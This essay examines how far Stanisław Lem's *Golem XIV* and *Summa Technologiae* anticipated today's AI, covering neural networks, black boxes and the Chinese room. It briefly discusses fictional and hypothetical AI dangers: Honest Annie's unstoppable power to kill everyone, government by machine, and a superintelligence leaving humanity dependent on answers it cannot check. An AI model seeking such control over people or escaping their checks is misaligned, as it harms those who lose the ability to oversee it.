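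Golem also says that Honest Annie, who releases nuclear energy by thinking and needs no outside electricity, could release it at a great distance and on a large scale. So she could kill everybody, and nobody could stop her by unplugging her. But Golem says this while explaining why neither machine interferes in human affairs, and Lem gives Annie no motive to attack humanity.

Lem's comments make it even harder to treat the ending as a forecast. In a note on his official website, he wrote that readers should take the events around Golem's parting from humanity "with tongue in cheek". He took the lectures more seriously, saying that most of Golem's opinions were his own in magnified form, though he rejected its advice that people should abandon their humanity. He was also proud of having published the idea of the selfish gene three years before the biologist Richard Dawkins. Orliński's examples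 come from the plot, not the lectures, so although the scenario can still be a good one, it is better described as a thought experiment than as a prediction.

### Did Lem inspire the warnings?

Orliński goes further and says "we can safely assume" that Lem also inspired the warnings that AI researchers now give. He says that Lem is a popular author in Silicon Valley and that some leading researchers are Poles, such as Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist.

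This is a guess, as Orliński more or less admits in his wording. Zaremba and Pachocki may well have read Lem at school, as many Poles do, but he does not quote either of them on Lem or on the dangers of AI. The suggestion also fits badly with his complaint that researchers avoid saying how and why AI would hurt anyone. If they had taken their fears from *Golem XIV*, they would have been able to say.

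Lem has American readers who connect him with today's AI. *How did Stanislaw Lem imagine advanced computer intelligence?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes Creve's description of Golem's moods and recommends the Golem section for its picture of how an artificial general intelligence is likely to behave. But this recommendation does not show that Lem influenced the people who build AI or warn about it.

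They could have found the idea of a machine that turns on its makers in many other places. Bereś traces it from the Jewish legend of the golem, the clay servant Lem named his computer after, through Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) to the films *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *WarGames*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. Far more people in Silicon Valley have probably seen *The Terminator* than have read *Golem XIV*.

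## How close does "Summa Technologiae" come to today's AI?

The readable part of Orliński's 2026 article does not mention *Summa Technologiae*, so it is hard to tell what he thinks of the book as a forecast of AI. His remarks there about jokes concern only Lem's fiction. In *Summa*, Lem wrote about thinking machines in his own voice, and he came closer to describing how engineers now build them than he did in *Golem XIV*.

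The headline of Orliński's 2021 article for *Duży Format*, the magazine of *Gazeta Wyborcza*, hints at his view. In English, the headline is "Neural Networks Won't Send Killer Robots Against Us. They Will Start to Influence Us". Palm (2023) lists the article in the bibliography of *GOLEMA XIV prognoza rozwoju ludzkiej cywilizacji a typologia osobliwości technologicznych*. An editor may have written the headline, but it is close to what Lem wrote in *Summa Technologiae* in 1964, when he expected other dangers from machines but no revolt. Orliński's 2026 argument about how AI could kill people is further from the book.

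### Intellectronics and the black box

Lem came to thinking machines through cybernetics. Majewski (2018), in *Between an Animal and a Machine*, a study of *Dialogi* and *Summa*, quotes Lem recalling that he read *Cybernetics*, the field's founding book, with a dictionary in hand, like Champollion deciphering the hieroglyphs. The book's author, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, and his colleagues had noticed that the same formulas described feedback in calculating machines and in nervous systems. Researchers were soon discussing machines that learn from experience. In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the Homeostat, a device that kept itself in balance as living bodies do.

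Marek Oramus therefore exaggerates when he says, in Culture.pl's *Sci-Fi Author Marek Oramus on Stanisław Lem*, that Lem wrote *Summa* "basically without any contact with Western materials". Lem had not yet seen Western futurology, but he knew the science, which already included learning machines.

"Intellectronics" was Lem's word for the technology of artificial thinking. He expected science to produce more information than scientists could handle, and thought civilisation would need machines to cope with it. The most important would be an intelligence amplifier, which would multiply mental power as engines multiply muscle power. This idea was not new either, since Ashby had proposed such an amplifier in 1956.

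Lem's thoughts on how to build an intelligence amplifier are more interesting. The energy researcher Tom Brown makes the best case for Lem as a prophet of AI in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* (2026), an essay that collects the main passages with page numbers. Brown quotes Lem's suggestion that people may not need to know how the amplifier works, and could treat it as a black box and care only about the results. Lem pointed out that nobody alive understands all the devices civilisation depends on, and that people use their own brains without knowing how they work. Since nature had made such brains without plans or calculations, he concluded that people could build a black box of any complexity without them. He called this approach "only a hypothetical possibility" for the time being, so he was not yet predicting that anybody would take it.

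He had a similar plan for scientific knowledge, which he called information farming. People would grow theories as nature grows organisms, producing a great many and keeping those that fit the facts, instead of waiting for scientists to think of them. Lem took heredity as his model, describing the genetic code as a language that produces viruses, hummingbirds and forests in accordance with the laws of thermodynamics and electrochemistry, without understanding them. He thought such a language was worth learning because "it constructs philosophers, while ours constructs only philosophies".

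Majewski interprets *Summa* as a utopian project in which humanity takes over its own evolution and redesigns the human body and mind, not mainly as a book about computers. He also complains that people praise Lem for accurate predictions of technology although "it is not easy to tell what that in fact meant". That is a fair criticism of the centenary tributes, but it applies less to Brown, whose readers can look up each passage.

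### Who would be in charge?

Lem saw that it would be a problem to take orders from a machine nobody understands. One section of *Summa* deals with the dangers of "electrocracy", or government by machine. He wrote that thinking machines would not revolt, because that common myth assumes they think like people. He expected instead "surprises, problems, and dangers that we cannot even imagine today". This is hardly a forecast, since almost anything that goes wrong would confirm it.

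Lem's question about control is more useful. Konior opens *Existential Technologies* with the passage in which Lem asks whether people control technology or technology controls them, and then wonders what human intentions could be "if not some further technology". A Big Think essay calls *Summa Technologiae*'s view of technology's role in human evolution detached rather than ethical, which may be why Lem raises the problem without saying what to do about it. *The Book No One Read*, in Nautilus, is gloomier and concludes that a technological civilisation can avoid decay only if humans become obsolete in one form or another.

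Lem returned to the problem in *Golem XIV*. Palm quotes the computer's warning that a higher intelligence could give people the fruits of its knowledge but not the knowledge itself, which would not fit in their minds. They would be in its care like a child who never grows up. The machine would not have to seize control, because people would go on accepting answers they could not check as long as the answers worked. Anyone who has let a chatbot write a program they could not have written has done this on a small scale. This describes the present better than a revolt would, though Lem was thinking of a far more powerful machine.

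### Did Lem expect AI to be evolved?

Brown says Lem was convinced that machine intelligence "would be evolved, rather than designed", and that he therefore anticipated the deep learning revolution, the success of large artificial neural networks since about 2012. The builders of those networks probably did not get the idea from *Summa*. Brown notes that the book attracted little attention, and a full English translation did not appear until 2014.

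In the early 1960s many researchers hoped to program intelligence as a set of explicit rules. Lem doubted that this was the best way to start. He wrote that a device that decides unambiguously what is true or false would be a poor model of the mind, and that one that works "so so" and "approximately" would be much better. He reasoned that evolution had produced approximate devices first, so they must have been easier to make. He named the perceptron, a simple artificial neural network invented by the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, as a promising example. Its parts were connected at random, and it learned to recognise digits and letters by practice. Lem thought that future perceptrons would "perhaps" bring people closer to understanding intuition.

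A large language model also begins as a network with random settings, usually billions of them. A computer runs text through the network, compares the network's prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts each setting slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Nobody writes down the rules of grammar or a list of facts about the world. According to *Życie ze sztuczną inteligencją* (Grabowski, 2025), developers then turn the model into a chatbot with supervised learning, which trains it on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the better ones.

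Growiec (2025), in *Najlepszy z możliwych światów* ("The Best of All Possible Worlds"), says experts agree that no one understands exactly what happens inside today's models. Lem was therefore right about three things that many specialists of his time would have disputed: the machines learn instead of following hand-written rules, they work by approximation, and their makers use them without understanding them. This is evidence against a sceptical view of Lem as a prophet, because he predicted how people would build AI and not just that they would.

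The perceptron already existed, so Lem did not have to imagine it. Neural networks were still a good choice, though not a safe one. In 1969 the American researchers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on what perceptrons could not do, and neural networks went out of fashion for years.

"Evolved" is a less accurate word for what happened. Evolution produces random variations, most of which die out. Training a language model is far more direct, because the computer works out which way to change each setting. Owczarek, in *Rozum wyzwolony. Golem XIV jako przykład osobliwości technologicznej*, draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom to argue that evolutionary methods are unlikely to produce a conscious machine because evolution is so wasteful. Engineers also design much of a language model themselves, deciding how to arrange the network, which texts to use and what counts as an error.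 It would be more accurate to say that they grow the model in a frame they have designed.

At the start of his essay, Brown quotes the line about philosophers in a way that makes the match look closer than it is. He replaces Lem's "ours", which refers to human language, with "design", so Lem seems to be comparing two ways of building AI. In the original wording, which Brown quotes further on, Lem is comparing human language with the genetic code. Lem did apply the idea to computers later, in *Golem XIV*, where engineers call their new method the "invisible evolution of reason".

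### Did Lem expect AI to be alien?

Brown also claims that Lem expected machine intelligence to be profoundly alien, with none of the traits that evolution left in living things. Lem reasoned that the human mind developed along one particular path, so a machine made another way need not resemble it. He wrote that people would one day be able to build an exact electronic copy of a living brain, "but no one is going to do it". He thought there would be no artificial people either, because nobody needed them.

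Part of this has held up. The companies that make language models did not copy a brain, and their models' abilities do not match human ones. A model may solve a problem that defeats most experts and then fail at something a child can do. Brown mentions this unevenness, which researchers call jaggedness, as a point in Lem's favour. The idea that AI is alien has also become respectable. *Sztuczne inteligencje i biologiczne mózgi* (Durka, 2025), a physicist's introduction to the subject, takes up the historian Yuval Noah Harari's suggestion that AI should stand for "alien intelligence".

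But a language model learns from things that people have written, and it picks up their jokes, prejudices, manners and ways of arguing. Developers then train it further towards answers that people like. The model may work quite differently from a brain, but its output is full of the human traits that Lem thought a machine would lack. His reasoning was sound as far as it went, but he seems to have missed that engineers could take a short cut by training machines on the writings of people, who had already evolved. None of the passages Brown quotes suggests that a machine might become intelligent by learning from books, and the perceptron in Lem's example learns only to tell the shapes of letters apart.

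Lem also underestimated the demand for artificial people, and here a sceptic of his foresight has the stronger case. Companies now sell chatbots as friends and romantic partners, and many users want them to be as human as possible.

Brown quotes a sentence from *Golem XIV* that fits today's chatbots better than the general claim about aliens does. In it, the computer has no personality of its own but can acquire any personality it chooses through contact with people. A chatbot will likewise play a pirate, a tutor or a sympathetic friend, though the user usually chooses the role.

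### The gramophone and the Chinese room

The machine in *Summa* that most resembles a chatbot is a giant gramophone. Lem imagined it holding a hundred trillion recorded answers, enough for every possible question. It replies correctly without understanding anything. It is also clumsy, because it cannot easily refer back to an earlier question or use one answer for several similar ones. Its designer keeps improving it until it can link facts, reason, and recognise the same content in different words, and by then it is an ordinary intelligent machine. Lem asked exactly when it had become conscious, and answered that the transition was fluid.

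Brown finds the gramophone "reminiscent of our chatbots". Only the improved machine resembles one, since a language model composes new answers rather than looking up recorded ones. But Lem was wrong about how the machine would come to reason. His designer adds the skills of reasoning one redesign at a time, whereas a language model acquires them largely through training. So the story that best describes what a chatbot does is about design, which fits poorly with Brown's claim that Lem expected intelligence to evolve.

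Lem's gramophone example also anticipates a famous argument by sixteen years. In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following a rule book, so well that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that a computer could handle symbols just as successfully and still understand nothing. Lem's first gramophone illustrates the same point, but Lem went on to argue that enough improvements would turn it into a thinking machine, whereas Searle did not believe that a better rule book would help.

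By the 1990s Lem sounded closer to Searle. He named his 1996 collection *Tajemnica chińskiego pokoju* after the Chinese room. In the extract from *Bomba megabitowa* that ZPE gives to schoolchildren, he wrote dismissively that computers had so far only processed signs without understanding them. He allowed that they might understand one day, so nobody can say that language models have refuted him. Philosophers still disagree about whether the models understand anything.

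His doubts damage his reputation as a forecaster, however. In 1964 Lem backed learning machines when they could barely read a digit. By the late 1990s neural networks were reading handwritten cheques for American banks, the sort of progress he had hoped for. Yet in the extract he saw only partial substitutes for reason. Anyone who wants to credit him with foreseeing today's AI has to rely on what he wrote more than thirty years earlier.
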